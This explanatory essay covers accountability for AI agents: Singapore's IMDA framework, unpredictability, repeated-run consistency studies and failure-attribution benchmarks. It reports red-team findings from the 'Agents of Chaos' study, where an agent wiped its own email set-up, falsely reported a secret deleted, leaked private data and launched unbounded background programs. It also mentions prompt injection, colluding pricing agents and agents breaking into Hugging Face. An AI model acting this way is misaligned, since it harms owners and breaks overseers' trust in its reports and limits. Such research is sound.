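# Accountability for AI agents: unpredictable action, spread responsibility and automation bias

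## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to plan and take several steps towards a goal set by a person. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts a reply for someone else to send, an agent can send the reply, issue a payment and change a record. When one of those actions does harm, someone has to answer for it. Law and public administration have long-established ways of holding officials and companies accountable, but AI agents make them more difficult to apply. An agent's actions are harder to foresee or reconstruct than an ordinary program's, and each agent usually involves several organisations. Human supervisors also tend to check less as a system becomes more reliable.

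Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy, pays back $40 and records the refund in the customer database. It does this a few hundred times a day. Then, over one weekend, it refunds several hundred orders that did not qualify and marks a few dozen honest customers as fraudsters. By Monday the shop has lost money and some of its customers cannot log in. Whether it built the agent or bought it, the shop is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to use.

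### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the parts of an agent in its guide for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. The language model reads the complaint and works out what to do. The instructions set the agent's role and limits in plain language, such as giving refunds only within 30 days. Memory holds information from earlier conversations or from stored documents such as the refund policy. An ordinary chatbot may have all of these, but an agent also has planning, the model's trained ability to lay out a series of steps, and tools, the software connections through which it acts. The refund agent has one tool that reads orders, another that writes to the customer database and another that moves money. Protocols are shared formats for these connections.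 The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other.

An error can start in any of these parts. The model may misread the request and plan for the wrong goal. It may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input. A customer may also hide a command in a complaint to steer the payment tool, an attack known as prompt injection. Where the error started matters for accountability because each part may come from a different company.

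IMDA distinguishes two properties of an agent that are easily confused. One is its action space, which is everything it is able and permitted to do and depends mainly on its tools and access rights. If the shop lets the agent read the customer database but not write to it, the agent cannot mark anyone as a fraudster, however badly it reasons. Computer-use agents have among the widest action spaces. They operate a screen, keyboard and browser, so they can do nearly anything a clerk at the same desk could do.

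Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act. It depends on how detailed the instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement: a person approves every action, approves the significant steps, approves only critical steps and failures, or observes and perhaps audits afterwards. An agent with few tools may have more autonomy than one with many, if the first runs unattended and the second has to stop at every step. Autonomy can also vary by task within one agent. Dayos, an enterprise automation company whose account IMDA reproduces, runs an IT helpdesk agent that handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer has to sign off on the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining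 10%, which include security changes.

The shop can limit its agent through either property. It can write "never refund more than $200" into the instructions, which works as long as the model complies. Or it can set the payment tool to reject anything above $200, whatever the model decides. IMDA prefers the second approach. Either way, the shop has made a choice in advance that someone can later ask it to defend.

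Many systems contain more than one agent, and IMDA describes three common arrangements:

- In a sequential arrangement, agents work one after another. One sorts the complaint, the next checks it against the policy and the last pays.
- In a supervised arrangement, a coordinating agent calls on specialised agents as it needs them.
- In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

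Splitting the work between agents lets the shop split the permissions too, so that the agent reading customers' messages can never make payments. But it also creates new ways to fail. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks those refunds.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. A narrow definition is more useful here, and the standard one comes from the study of public administration. Bovens, writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the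 forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Account-giving in this sense usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions the account, and the forum judges the conduct. Scholars have disagreed over whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition. Bovens holds that it does, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone but still get redress for people. A forum may also approve or reward. The consequences need only be possible, so a manager who explains the weekend's refunds to a satisfied board has still been accountable to it.

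Both actor and forum can be a person or an organisation, so the definition carries over fairly easily from ministries to companies. In the refund case, the head of customer service may answer to the chief executive, and the shop as a whole to its customers, a data-protection authority or a court. The chief executive asks about the money, and the authority asks about the false fraud markings. Bovens calls such differing demands from several forums the problem of many eyes. In his setting, a ministry routinely faces a parliament and an audit office, whereas a private shop may face no outside forum until somebody complains.

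Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. If the shop publishes a complete log of its agent's actions but nobody has the job of examining it, the shop has been transparent but has not been held to account. A spending cap on the payment tool is a form of control because it limits what the agent can spend in advance, without requiring anyone to explain the agent's actions. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect to be questioned later may well behave differently as a result.

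Responsibility and liability differ from accountability and from each other. A person or organisation is responsible for an action or outcome if it is rightly attributed to them, or if they have the task of preventing it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. English is unusual in having separate words for accountability and responsibility; Bovens notes that French, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent for "accountability".

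Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. An engineer who gave the refund agent write access it did not need bears some responsibility for the false fraud markings, even if nobody asks her about it. The head of customer service may have to account for the weekend to the board, although he made none of the technical choices. The shop may be liable to a customer under a rule that applies even if nobody was careless. Settling one of these questions does not settle the others, so a company that has paid compensation may still not have explained what happened.

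Cranefield and Oren take seriously the idea that the agent itself could be the actor. They ask what it would take for software agents to give accounts to one another, demand them and improve as a result, and they argue that a rational agent would put more effort into goals for which it could face a sanction. This may be a good way to design systems of many agents, but it does not help the customer who cannot log in. An agent can supply a record of its steps and perhaps answer questions about them, but it has no money to pay back, and if the shop withdraws its permissions, the shop bears the consequences. Cranefield and Oren set aside the human organisations that develop and deploy AI, so their proposal does not compete with holding those organisations to account. In the ordinary sense, it is still a person or an organisation that is accountable *for* an agent.

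### What accountability depends on

Bovens describes accountability as a relationship but does not list the practical conditions under which it works for a machine's actions. Those conditions follow fairly directly from the relationship's stages.

An actor has to know what happened before it can explain its conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who puts "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" at the start of the process. The shop can only guess at an explanation if it cannot tell whether the bad refunds came from an update to the model, a badly worded instruction or a hidden command in a customer's message.

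Accountability also requires an identifiable actor. The shop, the company that sold it the agent and the developer of the model may each blame the others, and a forum cannot proceed if it does not know whom to summon.

Judging a party's conduct means comparing what it did with what it should have done, which depends on what it could have foreseen. It is enough that someone at the shop could have foreseen the *kind* of harm, and an agent with a payment tool can plainly pay the wrong person. Nobody had to foresee that it would pay for one particular kettle on a Saturday night.

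Consequences make sense only for a party that had the power to prevent the harm and a realistic chance to use it. Penalizing someone who could not have changed the outcome is unlikely to improve the next one. Cranefield and Oren note that giving an account also protects the actor, who can point to circumstances outside their control.

Institutions often hold people accountable for things they could not foresee or control. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, a minister answers to parliament for everything the ministry does, including things the minister never heard about. The shop could likewise name a director who answers for whatever the agent does, so that the forum knows whom to call. But Bovens reports that such schemes raise moral objections when sanctions are involved, because the blame may have little to do with what the person did. Naming a director also would not explain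 what happened over the weekend. So *fair* accountability seems to require foresight and control, but there is hardly any accountability at all without established facts and an identifiable party.

### Singapore's framework and its three difficulties

IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework on 22 January 2026, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced it that day at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A press release from her ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first of its kind and says it builds on a general AI framework from 2020. The new framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they develop them in-house or buy them.

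The framework is voluntary guidance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places it among Singapore's existing non-binding frameworks and guidelines. A company that ignores it faces no consequences under it, so on Bovens's definition it does not make anyone accountable by itself. The consequences have to come from courts, regulators, customers and contracts.

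IMDA followed with version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and an update on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It added controls and logging to the core parts of an agent, discussed the risks that arise when agents interact, and made system complexity and the use of third-party agents factors in assessing risk. It also distinguished companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications, and included case studies from companies. To counter over-trust, it added practices such as tracking how often and how quickly human reviewers overrule an agent.

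In Section 2.2, IMDA starts from the position that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. This statement does not specify to whom they are accountable, though elsewhere IMDA tells deployers to give users enough information to hold the deployers to account. IMDA then gives three reasons why this accountability is hard to fulfil, all of which already appear in the executive summary of the January version.

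One difficulty is that an agent's actions emerge from its interactions rather than from fixed logic. In a conventional refund program, somebody wrote the rule that triggered the payment, and an investigator can find the line and its author. Nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to refund those particular orders. The payments resulted from the customers' wording, the policy text, the agent's memory and whatever its tools returned. IMDA observed in January that companies tend to assign responsibility according to static workflows, which fit agents badly. Emergent actions are harder to foresee, and it is harder to establish what happened because there may be no single rule to find. But foresight is only partly lost, since a shop that caps each refund and the daily total knows the most it can lose in a day, even if it cannot predict a single decision.

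Accountability is also difficult because many parties are involved. IMDA describes the parties behind a working agent as a value chain, which runs from model developers through platform, system and tool providers to the deployer and the end users. Its main advice is to settle their duties in advance. Bovens described the same difficulty in government as the problem of many hands, where outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a decision. The most direct effect is that it becomes harder to identify who is accountable. But IMDA also warns that deployers can find a supplier's agent hard to observe and control, so the shop may lack the facts and may have been unable to act on them.

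The remaining difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does instead of checking it. IMDA expects this to grow as people supervise more capable agents, especially those with a good record. Automation bias can weaken control even when everything else looks in order. Say the shop requires a clerk to approve every refund above $100. The log shows who approved each one and when, and anyone could foresee that some would be wrong. But after two thousand correct recommendations, the clerk approves the next one in a second, and her power to refuse it is mostly formal. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, with regular audits of whether it still works, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. Most refunds will therefore go out without human review, and the shop will control them largely through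 the tools, limits and instructions it chose before the agent started.

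## Why is it hard to predict what an agent will do?

Choosing an agent's tools and limits in advance requires some idea of what it will do with them. A programmer can predict what a conventional refund program will do by reading its code. The program looks up the order, compares its date with the 30-day limit, then pays or refuses. The programmer could map every path through it, and the same order always takes the same path.

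Nobody can draw that diagram for the refund agent. It reads the customer's message and picks a step, then reads what the tool returns and picks another, so its tenth step can depend on everything it read before it. Emergent actions, which nobody specified in advance, arise this way.

The contrast is a matter of degree, and IMDA notes that most agents in companies mix fixed rules with some autonomy. It expects more errors from an agent told to use its best judgement at every step than from one told to follow a set procedure. The shop can therefore make its agent somewhat more predictable by writing the procedure down, but the agent will then cope less well with complaints the procedure doesn't cover.

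### Where the variation comes from

An agent is hard to predict partly because chance affects what it does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. One different word early in a plan can lead the agent to use a different tool. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should produce exactly the same output.

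In practice, the model's output does not always repeat exactly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, trace the remaining variation to computer arithmetic. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and that order changes with how many other customers' requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference is enough to make a different token the most likely. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) adds two more causes on the supplier's side: reduced numerical precision and the spreading of requests across machines. A shop that rents its model controls none of this, and suppliers of reasoning models often do not let customers set the temperature.

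The agent also makes its plan at run time, and a vague request leaves room for many plans. "Sort out this customer's problem" could mean a refund, a replacement or an apology. The material the agent encounters as it works can change what it does. The shop can test the agent on a thousand complaints, but the next customer will write a new one, perhaps with a hidden command in it. An agent that reads the open web is more exposed to such input than one that reads only documents the shop's staff maintain.

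Memory changes an agent between tasks. If an agent is tested on Monday and on Tuesday saves a note that customers who mention a lawyer should get their money at once, the tests no longer describe how it will act on Wednesday. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, open-source agent software that lets an agent go further and edit even the files that hold its own operating instructions.

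Steps that are harmless alone can also do harm together. Looking up a customer's address is routine, and so is answering an email from a stranger, but sending the stranger that address is a data breach. A filter that checks one tool call at a time may allow both steps, which is a reason to have approvals that review whole sequences.

When several agents work together, each one's output becomes another's input, so all this variation passes from one agent to the next. IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially and that testing each agent alone cannot predict how the group will behave. If each agent could respond in ten ways, three agents would have 1,000 combinations and six would have a million. Most would probably make no difference to the customer, so the count overstates the practical problem. IMDA says researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create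 risks of a different kind.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave the same agent the same task repeatedly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

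From one run to the next, the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs more. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Inputs were less consistent for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", with a score of 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clearer tasks.

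Much of this variation was harmless. Searching for "alice" or "Alice" finds the same contact, and Yagubyan found that variation in tools predicted failure but variation in inputs did not. Where the sequence of tools was steady, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. The result for inputs is fairly reassuring for calendar entries, but less so for a payment tool, where one of the inputs is the amount. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025.

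Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released up to May 2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One set of tasks, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want bookings changed or refunded. The other, GAIA, consists of general questions that require browsing the web and working with files.

Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the outcome is the same every time. Four out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks with an average outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent could get that score if all five runs agreed on roughly three-quarters of the tasks and one run in five differed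 from the other four on the rest.

Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* records that GPT-5.5 had an overall consistency of 0.61 on the open-ended questions and 0.84 on the airline tasks. This measure also covers the choice and order of steps and the resources used. Better models have not reliably been more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem.

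An early version of the Princeton study made agents look more erratic than they were. The original formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all have the same result, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake, and still found that newer models had gained much more in accuracy than in reliability.

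In other experiments, outcomes varied more for some models and tasks than for others. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for two other models. In *ContractBench* (2026), eight of the 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation. These tasks involved expiring data or limits on the rate of requests, so the agent had to judge its timing. The other 25 had essentially the same outcome every time. A company can repeat its own tests to find out which of its tasks have variable outcomes.

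Totals are even steadier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, repeated its whole evaluation three times for two models. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. But *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs can have almost the same total and still disagree on many individual tasks. The shop may be able to forecast quite well how many refunds will go wrong next month, which is enough for a budget, but have little idea which customers will be affected.

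Asking an agent to rate its confidence helps a little. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent do this on a scale from 0 to 100 after every task. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 rated a success higher than a failure about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Long tasks and small error rates

Even an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can be unreliable over a long task. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. A 100-step task then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 0.999 per step, it is about 90%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

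This is a rough guide at best, because agents can notice and repair errors. If the agent fixes nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.1%, and the 37% becomes 90%. Rabanser and colleagues tested recovery by making 20% of tool calls fail, and most models did nearly as well as before. But in their published pseudocode, the test software retries those calls itself, so only about 2% of calls would have failed for good. An agent is also much less likely to catch a mistake such as misreading a refund policy, because, unlike a failed call, it produces no error message.

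The steps are also not independent. If the agent misunderstands the request at the start, many later steps may be wrong too, which concentrates the errors in a few runs. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate at each, the share of flawless runs could be as high as 99% if the errors all fall in the same runs, or as low as 0% if no run has more than one. A per-step success rate is therefore little help in predicting how a long task will go unless someone also measures whole tasks.

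### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the shop does measure whole tasks and finds no failures in 3,000 test refunds. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 refunds without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

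A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows 100 failures in 100,000 refunds, which the shop would reach in about eleven months at 300 a day. The shop would need about 300,000 clean runs, or nearly three years of refunds, to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The shop may reasonably accept a far higher rate, since a wrong refund does far less harm than a plane crash, but it should know which failure rates its 3,000 runs have ruled out.

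The bound also holds only if real use resembles the tests. The Princeton team reworded each task five ways, with typos and sentence fragments but the same meaning, and some models did noticeably worse. GPT-5.5 did as well on the reworded airline tasks as on the originals, so this weakness may be fading. Other differences between tests and real use are harder to remove. The supplier may update the model, or the agent's memory may fill up. And unlike a random customer, a fraudster who finds the one message in a thousand that triggers a payment will send it again.

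### Errors that pass from one agent to another

IMDA illustrates cascading errors with a supply chain in which a made-up stock figure leads later steps to order too much or too little. Suppose a stock-keeping agent's model makes up a number, so the agent reports 40 kettles when the warehouse holds 400. A purchasing agent with a target of 400 orders 360 more. A logistics agent books a lorry and storage space, and a pricing agent raises the price because kettles seem scarce. The shop ends up with 760 kettles at a price that puts customers off.

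Every agent after the first did its job correctly on the figure it received, so testing those agents one by one would have found nothing wrong. The false number also looks better supported each time another record repeats it. A warehouse worker would stop the error from spreading by counting the kettles, which another agent reading the same database could not do.

A single agent can carry an error from one step to the next, but in a group the error can also spread to other agents. The agents' behavior is even harder to predict when they belong to different companies, because neither company can inspect or test the other's agents. IMDA gives the example of rival pricing agents that watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models.

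### *Agents of Chaos*

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported on a live test for unexpected behaviour in six OpenClaw agents. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent operated around the clock on its own virtual machine, where it could run commands without restriction, and had memory files, email and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

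A researcher who did not own the agent, called Ash, emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed a "nuclear" option, asked for confirmation and wiped its own email set-up, which the owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

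In another case, the team planted an owner's bank account number, social security number and medical details in ordinary emails. The agent refused when a researcher asked for the social security number. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with nothing removed.

A researcher also told two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. They used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the waste was minor. More worryingly, in an earlier attempt Ash responded to a request to monitor a file by starting two background programs with no stopping condition and announcing that the set-up was complete. Given a simpler monitoring task, however, Ash checked for about three minutes, found no further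 changes and stopped.

The study cannot show how often any of this would happen, because its participants were looking for failures and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They needed only one example to prove that a weakness exists. The study also shows little about how agents act on their own, because people started most of the actions, software bugs often stopped scheduled tasks from running, and the agents rarely worked independently even when told to. Shapira and colleagues did not compare the agents with people, so we don't know how many human assistants would have forwarded that email.

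### Unpredictable in detail, foreseeable in kind

It would have been hard to predict that Ash would wipe its email set-up to protect a stranger's password, but that does not mean the harm was unforeseeable. An agent that can run any command on a machine can destroy what is on it. An agent that reads a mailbox full of bank details and answers strangers can leak them. Anyone who knows what access the owner has granted can foresee both risks without knowing how the model works.

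IMDA bases much of its risk assessment on this kind of reasoning. It tells companies to ask what sensitive data the agent can see, which outside systems it can reach, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. For example, staff can move a meeting that an agent scheduled for the wrong day, but they cannot take back an email to a customer.

Test results add to what a deployer can foresee. In the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A shop that now deploys a refund agent can therefore foresee wrong refunds, but it may not foresee how many. An agent can repeat the same mistake all weekend, whereas a clerk who misreads the policy makes only a few bad payments before a colleague notices.

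Reasoning from what an agent can access has limits. A computer-use agent could cause so many kinds of harm that listing them gives little help in deciding what to guard against. The reasoning also assumes that an agent stays within the access it has. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. And because it considers one agent at a time, it can miss harms that arise only between agents. A retailer can list "set prices" among the things its pricing agent can do, but whether those prices drift upwards together with a competitor's depends partly on the competitor's agent, which the retailer has never seen.

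## Can an agent's failure be traced to its cause?

After a bad weekend, the shop wants to find out which agent or component caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The shop has a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Finding the cause is still difficult because the trace is largely ordinary language, several steps may look wrong, and a second run may go differently.

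### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers have to define what counts as the cause of a failure before they can measure how well anyone finds it. Under both common definitions, the cause is a single "decisive" step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by correction. Take a failed trace, keep everything before step t, and replace the action at step t with a correct one. If the task then succeeds, step t was a decisive error. A trace may contain several of these, so they choose the earliest:

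t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it by inevitability. Failure is inevitable at step t if every feasible way of continuing from there ends in failure:

t* = the smallest t after which every feasible continuation fails.

The two can lead to different culprits, even though they sound nearly equivalent. Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 71 days ago.

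1. A coordinating agent passes the request to an order agent.
2. The order agent does not open the delivery record. It invents a delivery date 12 days ago.
3. A policy agent compares 12 days with the 30-day limit and recommends a $40 refund.
4. A checking agent, whose instructions are to compare every date with the delivery record, approves the refund without opening the record.
5. A payment agent, which pays every approved refund, sends the $40.

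Step 2 is the decisive step under the correction definition, because the policy agent would have recommended a refusal if it had been given the true date. Correcting step 4 would also have saved the $40, but step 2 came first. Step 4 is the decisive step under the inevitability definition, because nothing could stop the payment after it. The checking agent could still have caught the false date after step 2.

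Chen and colleagues state the rule behind this result. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, they attribute the failure to that agent. An investigator applying the rule needs facts such as whether the checking agent could open the delivery record and whether it did. But the blame also depends on what job the shop chose to give the checking agent in its instructions. If the shop had asked it to check only the arithmetic, the blame would move back to the order agent, even though the order agent would have done exactly the same thing in both cases.

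Part of this choice is implicit in the word "feasible". A language model's output is partly random, so a later agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing a mistake. Read literally, the definition would make failure inevitable only when the money leaves the account. The investigator can put the label on an earlier step only by assuming which agents should have noticed the mistake.

An engineer might sensibly fix both the order agent and the checking agent. Which one is labelled the cause matters more if they come from different companies, because the label could then influence who pays.

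*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that re-runs a step many times to measure how much the outcome changes. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among interacting steps rather than choose a single culprit. In the kettle trace, the loss required both the invented date and the missed check. If these two errors are added to a flawless run one at a time, the second triggers the loss. Each error comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit. This equal split doesn't account for what the checking agent was instructed to do. The software has been tested only on synthetic cases, in which its creators knew the right answer in advance.

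Many agent failures contain no single step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and looked in each for the earliest database change after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result. Only 66 failures (11%) had such a change. In the others, the agent could still have succeeded but stopped with the task unfinished, often after handing the customer to a human.

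### Who&When

Much of the later work starts from Who&When, a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, that Zhang and colleagues built. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions by browsing the web and reading files. All but one of the systems are teams that an algorithm called Captain-Agent assembled for one question each. The exception is Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents.

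Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They needed about 84 hours in all, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o analyse the logs. It was given the whole log at once, was given one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error.

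GPT-4o's best average score for naming the agent at fault was 53.5%, when it read the whole log at once. Its best average for naming the faulty step was 14.2%, when it read one step at a time. Random guessing averages about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

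The methods did better across many failures than on single ones. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method identified the web-browsing agent as the cause most often, as did the experts. This could help an engineer decide which agent to improve first, but it would not explain why the shop marked a particular customer as a fraudster.

### TraceElephant

The logs in Who&When record each agent's outputs but not its inputs, such as its instructions and the earlier messages it could see. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. In the kettle trace, the outputs would show the checking agent approving the refund, but developers would need the inputs to see whether anyone had given it the delivery record.

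Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, released in April 2026, records both. It has 220 failed traces: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, which repairs software. Because SWE-Agent is a single agent, its failures are traced to a component, such as the planner. A small program between each system and its language model copied every request and response. Each trace also comes with the system's configuration and a runnable copy of the system.

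The best method that only read the traces was a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps. It named the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. It also had the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. Without the answers, the scores fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

| What the investigating agent could see | Correct component | Correct step |
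|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No task description or system configuration | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Recording only an agent's outputs lowers the accuracy of tracing a failure by 12 percentage points for the component and 13 for the step. The 76% improvement that Chen and colleagues report is the relative gain in step accuracy from 17% to 30%.

Running the system again raised accuracy only a little, to 66.7% for the component and 33.3% for the step. The investigating agent proposed up to three possible causes, re-ran the system to each suspected step, steered it away from the mistake and watched the next three steps. The method never ran the task to the end, so it could show whether the agent's behaviour improved briefly but not whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

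Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the trace and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan at the start may look reasonable until something goes wrong much later.

The three expert annotators also disagreed about the answers. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues also report dividing the traces among the annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many traces these figures are based on. The annotators later settled every label by discussion. Some of the software's "wrong" steps may therefore be defensible, though this much disagreement probably cannot explain most of a 70% error rate.

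### Have later methods done better?

Scores on Who&When have risen considerably. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tracked how an error passed from step to step before attributing the failure. They found the decisive step in 50.0% of the Captain-Agent logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activity as it processes a trace, and scored 45.4% and 33.3% on the same two sets of logs, respectively.

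Progress is less clear on TraceElephant. ReCast found the step that caused the failure in 35.7% of the Captain-Agent traces and 27.0% of the Magentic-One traces. Chen and colleagues' re-running method had scored 26% and 28% when it was not given the correct answers, and 33% on both when it was.

These numbers are not really comparable. Jin and colleagues left out SWE-Agent. When they gave whole traces to GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, it found the step in only 15% and 8% of cases. Chen and colleagues had reported 22% and 23% for the same approach with the much older GPT-4o, even without the correct answers. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the two teams probably prepared or presented the traces differently. Results for a rival method, CHIEF, also vary. Liao and colleagues list it at 45.6% and 29.3% on Who&When, but Jin and colleagues got 39.8% and 24.1% when they ran it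 with another language model. That gap is larger than the lead Liao and colleagues claim over CHIEF.

The highest scores come from other test data. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% accuracy in identifying the decisive step, but its method scored only 31.0% and 25.9% when Jin and colleagues ran it on TraceElephant. ReCast reached 91.4% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on part of the same benchmark. Each run in Who&When Pro contains one deliberately planted error, so the correct label is certain, but a natural failure may contain several mistakes. Random guessing also scored 26% on Who&When Pro, compared with 6–13% on TraceElephant. For natural failures in long traces, the best methods still miss the decisive step more than half the time.

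Liao and colleagues also had to build assumptions about each agent's duties into their software. When correcting any of several steps might have saved the task, the software selects one using fixed "responsibility-boundary" rules. These rules distinguish, for example, the agent that wrote a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. A company that used the tool in a dispute would also be adopting its rules.

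### Testing a diagnosis by making the correction

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that researchers define the cause of a failure by what would have happened after a correction, but many of their methods rely on reading the finished transcript without making the correction. A reader cannot always tell from a transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. For instance, an agent that repeats the same search ten times may be failing because of the repetition, or it may be repeating itself because an earlier agent gave it the wrong name to look for.

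High scores can also come from patterns in the labels. On the data Naagarajan and Streif tested, always picking the last step as the decisive one was right 67–96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance.

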